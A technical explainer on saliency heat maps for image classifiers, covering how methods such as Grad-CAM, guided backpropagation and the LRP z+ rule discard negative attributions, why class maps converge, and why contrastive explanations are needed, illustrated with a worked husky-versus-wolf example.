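# Saliency methods that discard negative attributions, and what their users cannot see

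## How a heat map is computed and where negative values are removed

A saliency method explains an image classifier's output for one picture by producing a heat map, or saliency map. The map is laid over the picture and gives each region a number for its importance to that output. Engineers use these maps to look for faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. For example, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that a network trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. Most of the doctors in its training pictures were men, and nearly all of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%.

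A saliency method gives each part of the input a number, called its attribution, which is positive if that part raised the score being explained and negative if it lowered it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual display, with positive values in red and negative values in blue. A heat map that keeps both is called a signed map. Many popular methods instead set negative values to zero, which is called clipping, or drop the sign in some other way. Users of a clipped map see which parts of an image raised the score of a class, but not which parts lowered it. Grad-CAM clips in its standard form, and Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, call it arguably one of the most popular methods of its kind.

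What exactly goes missing depends on the step at which a method removes the sign, so the computation has to come first.

### From pixels to class scores

Most of these methods apply to convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. At every position, a filter computes how strongly the patch beneath it matches a pattern that the network learned in training. The results for one filter form a grid of numbers called a feature map, and each number is an activation. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, while those in the last layers respond to something closer to object parts. Later feature maps are also coarser. In VGG-16, a standard network in saliency research, the last ones measure 14 × 14, so each activation corresponds to a sizeable patch of the image.

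After each convolution, the network usually applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting feature map has no negative entries. Later weights determine whether a pattern counts for or against a class.

The final part of the network turns the feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

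p(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(c′)), where the sum runs over all classes c′.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3 can't be judged high or low without knowing the others. Saliency methods usually explain the score, or logit, of one chosen class.

Many saliency methods use gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly and everything else stayed fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all these rates in a single pass from the output back to the input.

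Nobody proposes to remove ReLU from the network, where it is part of the model. When a saliency method also applies ReLU, that is a choice about what to display.

### Class activation mapping

The simplest case is class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced for networks with a particular ending. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z for the number of positions. The network first averages each feature map over the whole grid, a step known as global average pooling:

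Fₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

It then takes a weighted sum of these averages, with one weight wₖ for each feature map and each class:

S = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ

Because both steps consist only of adding and multiplying by constants, one can swap their order. Take the weighted sum at each position first, and call the result M:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map, and its average over the grid equals the score, S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j). Enlarged to the size of the image, the map shows where in the image the score came from. Zhou and colleagues use sums where this version uses averages, which changes only a constant factor. They also set the bias, a fixed number that many networks add to each class score, to zero. If there is a bias, the map's average equals the score minus the bias.

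The formula for M contains no ReLU, so M is negative wherever feature maps with negative weights outweigh those with positive ones. The score is the average of all entries in M, including the negative ones. Replacing the negative entries with zero raises the average above the score by the total size of the removed values divided by the number of entries in M.

### Grad-CAM

CAM works only where average pooling and a single layer of weights follow the last feature maps. Many networks have several further layers there, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the missing weight with an averaged gradient. Their method first runs the image through the network and picks a class with score y. It then backpropagates from y to the chosen feature maps and averages the gradient over each map:

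αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Software then usually rescales L to a fixed range and enlarges it to the size of the picture.

In a CAM network, the gradient of the score with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ/Z at every position, so αₖ equals wₖ/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the same as the CAM map up to a constant factor, which the rescaling removes. The only real difference is the clipping, which the Grad-CAM paper added because it helped the method locate objects.

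In other networks the averaged gradient is an approximation, and Grad-CAM values, with or without their sign, do not add up to the score. The error can be large. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a VGG-type network in which the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. Grad-CAM still put positive values there, and the map's magnitude inside that strip was about 22% of the whole map's magnitude. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position instead of averaging the gradients, scored zero on the same test. A signed Grad-CAM map therefore accounts exactly for a score only in a CAM network, because restoring the sign does not correct the other errors that arise in other networks.

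### A worked example

For example, a CAM network might classify a picture of a dog-like animal with a collar, standing in snow, as either "husky" or "wolf". To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the head, collar and snow as the only regions, and each number as a region's whole contribution, so that the contributions add up to the class score. For "husky", the head contributes +6, the collar +2 and the snow −5, giving a score of 3. For "wolf", the contributions are +6, −3 and +1, giving a score of 4. The network classifies the animal as "wolf", with a probability of 73%.

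The clipped map for "husky" has the values 6, 2, 0. It correctly shows that the head and the collar raised the husky score, but not that the snow lowered it from 8 to 3. The clipped map for "wolf" has the values 6, 0, 1. The values add up to 8 for "husky" and 7 for "wolf", so a user who judged by the total amount of colour would wrongly expect the network to have answered "husky".

If the snow contributed −1 to "husky" instead of −5, the husky score would rise to 7, and the network would classify the image as "husky" with a probability of 95%. The clipped husky map would still be 6, 2, 0. The heat map is therefore the same whether "husky" narrowly loses or easily wins.

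### Four places where the sign can disappear

**In the finished map.** Grad-CAM first adds up the positive and negative terms at each position, so evidence against the class still cancels evidence for it where the two coincide. The ReLU then removes any negative totals. This loss is easy to undo. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe what they call a counterfactual explanation, a map made by reversing the sign of the gradients and running the rest of the method unchanged. For "husky" this gives 0, 0, 5, which is the part that the ordinary map omits. Subtracting the counterfactual map from the ordinary one restores 6, 2, −5, provided that the two have not been rescaled separately. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, remarks that the map before the ReLU should arguably count as the original explanation, since some areas really do contribute negatively. Cai's own method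 still uses a ReLU, but only at this last step.

When positive aggregation removes negative values **in the gradients or weights, before the sum**, evidence against a class can appear as evidence for it. Suppose the snow's −5 for "husky" comes from two feature maps, each with an activation of 1: one for white texture, with weight +3, and one for open ground, with weight −8. Clipping the finished map turns −5 into 0. Clipping the weights first removes the −8 and leaves +3, so the snow appears as evidence for "husky". For "wolf", suppose the same feature maps have weights +3 and −2, which give the +1 from before. Clipping these weights also leaves +3, so the snow looks the same in both maps even though it lowered the "husky" score and raised the "wolf" score.

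The best-known method of this type is *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which sets negative gradients to zero and then takes a weighted average of the rest. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, showed that the weighting has very little effect, although its general formula uses second and third derivatives. In the version that programmers use, the factor for each position simplifies to 1/(2 + c), where c is a correction that is usually small. Most of the factors in one sample image lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and across 10,000 images they again clustered around one half. The method therefore amounts to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients deleted. Lerma and Lucas also found that some software labelled simply "Grad-CAM" deletes negative gradients too, so users cannot always tell from a method's name which sign will be lost.

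Outside CAM networks, this early clipping can reverse the sign of a feature map's weight. If the gradient of a feature map is +2 at one position and −6 at another, the average is −2, and Grad-CAM counts the feature map against the class. Setting the −6 to zero before averaging raises the average to +1, so the feature map counts in favour of the class.

Related methods apply the ReLU at other steps. In Cai's formulas, LayerCAM clips the gradient at each position, and an element-wise variant of Grad-CAM clips each product of gradient and activation. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) clips the feature maps themselves, because some newer networks use StarReLU, an activation function whose output can be negative. In these networks, a negative term in the sum can come from a negative activation rather than a negative weight, and a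 negative activation with a negative weight gives a positive term. The sign of a Grad-CAM value is therefore harder to interpret than it is after an ordinary ReLU.

Other methods carry a signal from the output back to the pixels, and some of them discard negative values at each layer (positive-only propagation). Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through a ReLU only if the neuron was active in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive.

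The z⁺ rule does something similar within layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that start with the class score and divide it among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the layer below that, and so on. Under this rule, which also goes by the name α₁β₀, each neuron passes its share down only to inputs that contributed positively to it, in proportion to those contributions. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives the formula as

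Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (zᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / (Σₖ (zₖwₖⱼ)⁺ + bⱼ⁺) ] Rⱼ

where R is a neuron's share, z its activation, w a weight, b a bias, and the raised plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero. If the score at the top is positive, no negative number can ever appear below it. Ancona and colleagues point out that deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind this rule, assumes an input without negative evidence, and they found that the assumption did not hold for the tasks they studied.

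Repeatedly deleting negative values can also remove evidence for the class. If a collar lowers the activation of a hidden neuron that itself lowers the husky score, the collar raises the score through that neuron, and the ordinary gradient along this route is positive. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule both stop at the hidden neuron because its effect on the score is negative, so the collar receives no attribution by that route. Clipping only the finished map would not block the route.

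Some methods take absolute values, which turns negative values into positive ones. The oldest gradient maps show the size of the gradient at each pixel but not its sign. FullGrad, a later method, starts with signed terms for the pixels and the network's biases. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these terms add up exactly to the score, but FullGrad takes their absolute values to make a picture. Taking absolute values of the finished husky map gives 6, 2, 5. The user can see that the snow mattered a great deal and will probably conclude that it helped.

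The table shows the example under each treatment except positive-only propagation, which has an effect of its own only when there is more than one layer.

| Treatment | "Husky": head, collar, snow | "Wolf": head, collar, snow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed map | 6, 2, −5 | 6, −3, 1 |
| Finished map clipped | 6, 2, 0 | 6, 0, 1 |
| Negative weights dropped before the sum | 6, 2, 3 | 6, 0, 3 |
| Absolute value of the finished map | 6, 2, 5 | 6, 3, 1 |

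These differences also appear in real networks. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, computed two heat maps for each image, one for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest, and measured the correlation between them. The average was 0.03 for Grad-CAM, which clips only at the end, 0.37 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.48 for FullGrad. It was 0.99 for guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, so their maps hardly depended on the class. The effect of discarding negative values therefore varies by method. A clipped Grad-CAM map is incomplete but still specific to its class.

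### Blank maps

When a signed map has no positive entries, clipping sets every value to zero, and the user gets a blank picture.

*Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) explains that a negative averaged gradient makes its entire feature map contribute negatively, most strongly where the activation is highest. A few strong feature maps with negative weights can be enough to bring the weighted sum of all the maps below zero everywhere.

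A blank map also does not imply that the network rejected the class. In a CAM network without biases, an all-negative map does mean a negative score, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If "husky" scores −2 and "wolf" scores −5, the network still gives "husky" a probability of 95%, even though its map is blank. In networks with more layers after the feature maps, a blank map does not even imply a negative score. Francesco Grimaldi described such a case in the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam*. A small network for handwritten digits recognised a "4" with a probability of 0.999, but the Grad-CAM maps for "4" and "9" were both blank. Without the final ReLU, the values went down to about −50 for "4" and −14 for "9", which revealed something odd that the blank maps had hidden. Someone suggested in reply that the gradients for the correct class were mostly negative, perhaps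 because the output had saturated, in which case they would be a poor guide to what mattered. That is plausible, but the thread ends without a test of it.

Values that are truly close to zero produce much the same picture. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports Grad-CAM maps with pixel values so small that some stayed dark even after rescaling. One known cause is explaining the probability of a class instead of its logit. When the probability is almost 1, it can hardly rise further, so its gradient nearly vanishes. Cai shows a picture of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The map for the logit highlighted the animal, but the map for the probability did not.

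A blank map can therefore mean that nothing in the image affected the score, that the gradients had vanished, or that large parts of the image pushed the score down. After clipping, contributions of −4, −9 and −2 look the same as contributions of 0, 0 and 0. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, which tests saliency methods on questions about pictures of simple objects, reports that Grad-CAM returned all zeros for some items. It calls these maps uninformative and excludes the items from its analysis, so its results cannot show how many of those items contained strong evidence against the answer.

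The same ambiguity affects every dark area of an ordinary clipped map, where it is much harder to notice. The snow in the husky map has a value of 0 whether it contributed −5, −1 or nothing. Checking is easy, at least for methods that clip only at the end. For example, the Grad-CAM function in Captum, a widely used explanation library for PyTorch, has a setting that turns the final ReLU on or off. Even with the ReLU off, common plotting code can hide which values are negative, because it stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This turns the 6, 2 and −5 of the signed husky map into 1, 0.64 and 0, so the snow is again just the darkest part of the picture. A signed map needs a colour scale with zero fixed in the middle.

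## Mathematical analysis of passing back only positive contributions

Guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule produce nearly the same heat map whichever class they explain. Researchers have shown mathematically why discarding negative values at every layer has this effect.

### The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP with the requirement that the neurons' shares of the class score, or relevances, add up to that score in every layer. The basic rule is

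Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] Rₖ

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ the weight of its connection to neuron k in the layer above, and Rₖ the relevance of neuron k. In other words, neuron k divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. An input that pushed against the total gets a share with the opposite sign. At the level of pixels, Bach and colleagues interpret negative relevance as evidence against the class.

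This rule runs into trouble when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received +10 from one input and −9.9 from another, the total is 0.1, so the inputs get +100 and −99. These shares do add up to 1, but a tiny change in either input would alter them enormously. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), the alpha-beta rule was a response to such blow-ups. It divides the positive and the negative contributions separately:

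Rⱼ = Σₖ [ α (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ − β (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ ] Rₖ

The superscripts + and − denote the positive and negative parts. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) requires α − β = 1, which keeps the total unchanged, and β ≥ 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two inputs get +2 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, which is the z⁺ rule, they get 1 and 0. The preference for one setting was partly aesthetic. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps".

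Setting β above zero restores negative values, but they don't measure the strength of the evidence against the class. Contributions of +10 and −0.1 would also get +2 and −1, because β alone determines how much negative relevance a neuron passes back. Another variant, LRP-γ, avoids this by modifying the weights. Khakzar and colleagues describe the rule as adding γ times each weight's positive part to that weight. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows without limit, it approaches the z⁺ rule.

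Bach and colleagues constructed a rule that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the score, and they called the result unrealistic for many classification problems. The z⁺ rule also gives every input the same sign as the score.

Deep Taylor decomposition offers a justification for the z⁺ rule, deriving it by approximating each layer around a "root point", an input at which the neuron's relevance is zero. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that if the root points stay constant for small changes of the input, the theory reduces to roughly the gradient times the input. If the root points vary with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any heat map, so the theory permits the z⁺ rule but gives no reason to prefer it. In a small random network, every rule Sixt and Landgraf tested also gave some root points outside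 the region where the approximation holds.

### Why the maps for different classes converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, wrote the z⁺ rule as a chain of matrix multiplications. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Here, each layer's matrix Z has one column for every neuron in the layer above, and the column lists the fractions of that neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. The fractions are never negative. For a network with n layers, the pixels receive

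r = Z₁Z₂⋯Zₙv

where v contains the score of the explained class and zeros for all the others. The matrices depend on the image and the network, so choosing another class changes only v.

Their theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit. The matrices must be bounded and have no column of zeros. If the limit also has no column of zeros, and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product of the matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. All columns of such a matrix are multiples of a single column c, so multiplying it by any vector v gives a multiple of c. The class being explained can then change only the scale of the saliency map, or flip its sign if the score is negative, and the usual rescaling for display removes the difference in scale.

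Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if there is no position where both are non-zero, which means that the two neurons pass their relevance to separate sets of inputs. Sixt and colleagues take the conditions to hold in a dense layer, where every neuron is connected to every neuron in the layer below.

The proof can be pictured geometrically by drawing the columns of Z₁ as arrows from one point. Since no entry is negative, the arrows all lie in the positive quadrant, and together they span a cone. Each column of Z₁Z₂ is a sum of these arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone; only a negative weight could put it outside. The columns of Z₁Z₂Z₃ lie inside the cone spanned by the columns of Z₁Z₂, and with every further layer the cone shrinks towards a single direction.

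A network with two neurons per layer shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer has the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The explanation of one class starts from (1, 0) and that of the other from (0, 1). For comparison, the table also shows the signed matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5 for neurons that each have one positive and one negative input.

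| Layers passed | Positive matrix, from (1, 0) | Positive matrix, from (0, 1) | Signed matrix, from (1, 0) | Signed matrix, from (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 2.5, −1.5 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.50016, 0.49984 | 0.49984, 0.50016 | 16.5, −15.5 | −15.5, 16.5 |

With the positive matrix, the difference between the two classes shrinks to a fifth at each layer. After five layers it is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 of its original size, too small to see in a picture. With the signed matrix, the difference doubles at each layer and ends up 32 times its original size.

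The signed matrix also shows why people clip negative contributions. It turns a score of 1 into 16.5 and −15.5, which nearly cancel, and it amplifies irregularities as much as real differences. Starting values of (0.50, 0.50) stay the same, but (0.51, 0.49) becomes (0.82, 0.18). In a network with millions of connections, such growth can produce noisy maps, whereas the z⁺ rule produces smooth ones.

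### From the theorem to real networks

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so a theorem about infinite products matters only if convergence is fast. In a simulation with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the product of random non-negative matrices converged exponentially. After seven multiplications, it had converged to a single direction, up to rounding error.

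They then tested trained networks by putting two random lists of relevances into an upper layer, passing both down, and measuring the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. Under the z⁺ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also exceeded 0.99, so a few negative numbers don't guarantee the growth in the example above. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence in VGG-16 was weaker, but the maps were noisier. The basic rule did not converge.

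Convolutional layers slow the process because each neuron takes input from only a small patch, so neurons at distant positions share no inputs until several layers further down. Many users of LRP therefore apply the basic rule in the dense layers at the top of a network and the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and Landgraf accept that the resulting maps change with the class, but only coarsely. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the dense layers can brighten or dim each of the 64 cells, but the finer pattern inside each cell stays fixed. Sixt and colleagues found that combining the rules did not prevent convergence across the whole image in ResNet-50, whose last grid is only 7 × 7. According to their analysis, contrastive variants of LRP, which subtract one map from another, do not remove the underlying problem either.

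The CLEVR-XAI benchmark paper suggested that convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers, because in its tests the z⁺ rule was good at highlighting the object that a question was about. Sixt and Landgraf replicated the set-up and compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer and for a different question. The maps changed considerably when the question changed, but not when the answer did. The network combines the question with the image features before its later layers, so a new question changes the activations. A z⁺ map can therefore find the right object without depending on the answer it is supposed to explain.

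Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test images contain only one class of object. They also accept that the problem may not matter for some uses. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features are enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. This reasoning does not apply when a user wants to know what evidence counted against a class.

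### How DeepLIFT keeps the signs connected

DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method in their tests that did not converge. It was designed to explain how the output for an input differs from the output for a neutral reference, such as an all-black image (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*). The attributions add up to this difference and can be positive or negative.

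In the earlier example, the collar raises the husky score by lowering a hidden neuron's activation. If the activation falls from 5 to 3 and the neuron affects the score with a weight of −1, DeepLIFT multiplies the change of −2 by the weight and assigns the collar +2, whereas the z⁺ rule would assign it nothing.

DeepLIFT handles positive and negative contributions separately but lets each feed the other. For inputs above their reference values, Sixt and colleagues write the step from layer l + 1 down to layer l as

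r⁺(l) = W⁺r⁺(l + 1) + W⁻r⁻(l + 1)

where W⁺ and W⁻ contain the positive and negative weights, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the two kinds of relevance. To check whether this mixing was what prevented convergence, they removed it. In the altered version, r⁺ passed only through positive weights and r⁻ only through negative ones. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices, as under the z⁺ rule. The negative chain fares no better, because multiplying two matrices without positive entries gives a matrix without negative entries. As the theory predicted, this version converged, and it was among the fastest to do so. Negative values therefore have to interact with positive ones on the way down. Carrying them along in a separate channel is not enough.

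Even a signed method can lose information when a neuron combines opposing contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers by computing a − ReLU(a − b). For a = 5 and b = 3, the output is 3. The gradient and Rescale, DeepLIFT's simpler rule for ReLUs, both give all the credit to b. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule averages the effect of the positive part of the ReLU's input with and without the negative part, and does the same for the negative part. It gives a and b 1.5 each.

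### Guided backpropagation as image reconstruction

The rank-1 theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, which keeps the network's negative weights and clips the signal between them. Write y for the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and R for the gradient that arrives from above. Ordinary and guided backpropagation then pass on

ordinary: 1[y > 0] · R

guided: 1[y > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that the extra condition makes the method partly reconstruct the input image.

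Suppose an image patch with values (1, 0) activates four filters, two with weights (0.8, 0.6) and two with weights (0.8, −0.6). In each pair, one filter raises the class score with a weight of +1 and the other lowers it with a weight of −1. The ordinary gradient is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the two filters that lower the score, and the other two add up to (1.6, 0), a scaled copy of the patch. For a class whose four score weights have the opposite signs, the sum is again (1.6, 0).

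The same thing happens on a larger scale in a network with random weights. A filter responds only if it has a positive dot product with the patch, and when many of these filters are added, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel. Nie and colleagues proved that in a three-layer convolutional network with normally distributed random weights and enough filters, the guided map approximates the input, regardless of the class being explained. For 3 × 3 colour patches, about a thousand filters are enough to keep the estimation error below 0.1. Small patches are essential. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons still produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

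Trained networks reconstruct less of the image because their filters respond only to certain patterns. Early filters don't respond to patches without edges, and later ones remove more of the background, which leaves a clean outline of the object. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. To explain why the outline doesn't depend on the class, Nie and colleagues assume that the neurons of VGG-16's first dense layer have similarly distributed weights, and they illustrate this with only two neurons. Their account does fit an experiment in which tiny changes to the pixels of a panda picture made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map stayed almost the same, as expected of a reconstruction.

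Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extended this account to the z⁺ rule and other methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They define a "negative filtering rule" as one that deletes terms during backpropagation and thereby increases the inner product between the signal reaching a layer and that layer's activations. (The inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results.) Deleting negative terms has this effect because activations after a ReLU are never negative.

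Their first theorem reaches the same conclusion as Nie and colleagues for a network with one hidden layer, but assumes only that the random weights have no preferred direction. Their second theorem shows that, from one layer to the next, a signal that matches the hidden activations gives a map closer to the input than a random signal does, provided the hidden neurons' weight vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. Similarity to the input therefore increases as the signal passes back through the layers.

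A test of the first theorem matched its prediction. Weights drawn evenly from a ring, which favour no direction but are not normally distributed, gave maps about as close to the input as normally distributed weights did. Weights drawn independently from a uniform distribution, which favour some directions, gave maps much less close to it. The weights of a trained VGG-16 met the conditions of the second theorem less well than random weights did, and its maps resembled the input less.

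Zheng and colleagues also present an experiment against the rank-1 explanation. Replacing upper-layer weights with random ones left the maps recognisable, but setting most of those weights to zero removed much of the maps' content. They argue that the earlier theory predicts no change in either case. This claim seems too strong, because matrices made up mostly of zeros can easily have all-zero columns or columns at right angles, which the rank-1 theorem excludes. The two accounts are compatible for the z⁺ rule, but only the newer one also covers guided backpropagation.

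### Do such maps show the information that a network used?

Zheng and colleagues read these maps more favourably than earlier critics did. They argue that the maps show which input information a network used, and that people are wrong to treat them as scores. This view has some support, because in a trained VGG-16 the maps of a bird kept its edges but lost the surrounding leaves and branches, so they do reflect what the network's layers filter out.

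One experiment tested whether the maps contain the information behind a decision by giving guided maps to a ResNet-18 as if they were ordinary images. It measured how closely the class-weighted features before the final layer matched those for the original image. In one group of images, the map produced nearly the same features as the original, while in the other the features changed considerably. The network had classified the original images correctly more often in the first group.

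This is evidence that the maps contain useful information, but a partial copy of the image would contain it too. The obvious control is an edge-filtered copy made without the network, but Zheng and colleagues compared their maps only with images from which they had removed low-scoring pixels. Their first theorem also makes the word "used" hard to defend, because the map reproduces the input even in a random network that has learned nothing. The maps show only which parts of the image got through to active neurons.

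Even if one accepts the favourable reading, the map still lacks the information that clipping removed. In the husky example, the network used the head, the collar and the snow for both classes. A map of the information it used could show all three, but not that the snow lowered the husky score and raised the wolf score. Such a map might help an engineer see what the early layers respond to, but it can't explain why the network preferred one class to another.

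### Why Grad-CAM is a different case

These results do not apply to Grad-CAM, which uses ordinary gradients and clips negative values only once, at the end, so it does not produce a chain of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that do not converge.

The exception is Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it inherits the limitations of guided backpropagation. The Grad-CAM map determines which regions are highlighted and depends on the class, but the sharp edges within those regions come from the guided backpropagation map, which would look almost the same for any other class.

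## Why explaining a choice requires the scores of two classes

Without its final ReLU, Grad-CAM gives a signed map that changes with the class. The map still explains only one class score, while the network's choice depends on how the scores compare. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates "pointwise" explanations, which explain why a network chose a class, from "contrastive" ones, which explain why it chose one class over another. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation are pointwise, and restoring their negative values doesn't make them contrastive.

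In the husky example, subtracting one signed map from the other gives the contrast:

| | Head | Collar | Snow | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed map for "husky" | 6 | 2 | −5 | 3 |
| Signed map for "wolf" | 6 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| "Husky" minus "wolf" | 0 | 5 | −6 | −1 |

The head is the brightest region in both clipped maps, but it added the same amount to both scores, so it did not affect which class scored higher. The collar contributed 5 more to "husky" than to "wolf", and the snow contributed 6 more to "wolf" than to "husky", so "wolf" scored higher by 1.

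Nobody could work this out from the signed husky map alone. If the snow had also contributed −5 to "wolf", it would have had no effect on the choice and "husky" would have won by 5, but the husky map would still be 6, 2, −5.

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows the same problem with a photograph of a bird. The network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 73% and "black-footed albatross" 22%. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. This is correct, because both scores depend on the bird, but it doesn't explain why the fulmar's score was higher.

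### Changing an attribution without changing any prediction

Wang and Wang also have a more general argument against explaining one score at a time. In a linear model, the score of class t is a weighted sum of the input features:

S(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ(t) xᵢ

The natural attribution for feature i is wᵢ(t) xᵢ. Adding the same number δ to the weight of feature i in every class changes every score by δxᵢ, so the differences between scores and all the probabilities stay the same. However, the attribution of feature i changes by δxᵢ for every class.

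Suppose the snow is a feature with the value 1, and we add 6 to its weight for both "husky" and "wolf". Its contribution to "husky" rises from −5 to +1, and its contribution to "wolf" rises from +1 to +7. The scores are now 9 and 10, and the probability of "wolf" is still 73%. The changed model also gives the same probabilities as the original for every other image. But on the signed husky map, the snow has changed from evidence against "husky" to evidence for it. Only the snow's contribution to "husky" minus its contribution to "wolf" is unchanged, at −6.

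*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the corresponding point about deep networks. Adding the same function of the image to every class score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss, the number that training minimises. A network's predictions therefore don't determine the sign of a single-class attribution. Trained networks don't necessarily contain large arbitrary terms of this kind, though. Their score gradients are highly structured, which the shift argument alone doesn't explain.

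The problem does not arise in a network with only one output, which many engineers use when there are just two classes. A function called the sigmoid turns that output into the probability of one class, and the remaining probability belongs to the other. Each feature's single weight then equals the difference between the two weights it would have in a network with two outputs. In a husky-or-wolf network of this type, the contributions could be 0, +5 and −6, and an ordinary signed map would already be contrastive. Wang and Wang argue that explanations for networks with more outputs should be consistent with this case.

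### Mean, max and weighted contrast

With more than two classes, one has to decide what to subtract. Write φₜ(i) for the attribution of region i to class t, and C for the number of classes. Wang and Wang compare three options:

- Mean contrast: φₜ(i) − (1/(C − 1)) Σ φₛ(i), where the sum runs over all classes s other than t.
- Max contrast: φₜ(i) − φᵣ(i), where r is the highest-scoring class other than t.
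- Weighted contrast: φₜ(i) − Σ αₛ φₛ(i), with the same sum as in mean contrast and αₛ = exp(S(s)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where k also runs over all classes except t.

The weight αₛ is the probability the network would assign to class s if class t were not available. In each option, the subtracted weights add up to 1, so the δ from the shift argument cancels out.

Adding a third class, "fox", shows how they differ. The head contributes +2 to its score, the collar 0 and the snow +1, for a total of 3. When the explained class is "husky", "wolf" gets a weight of 0.73 and "fox" 0.27.

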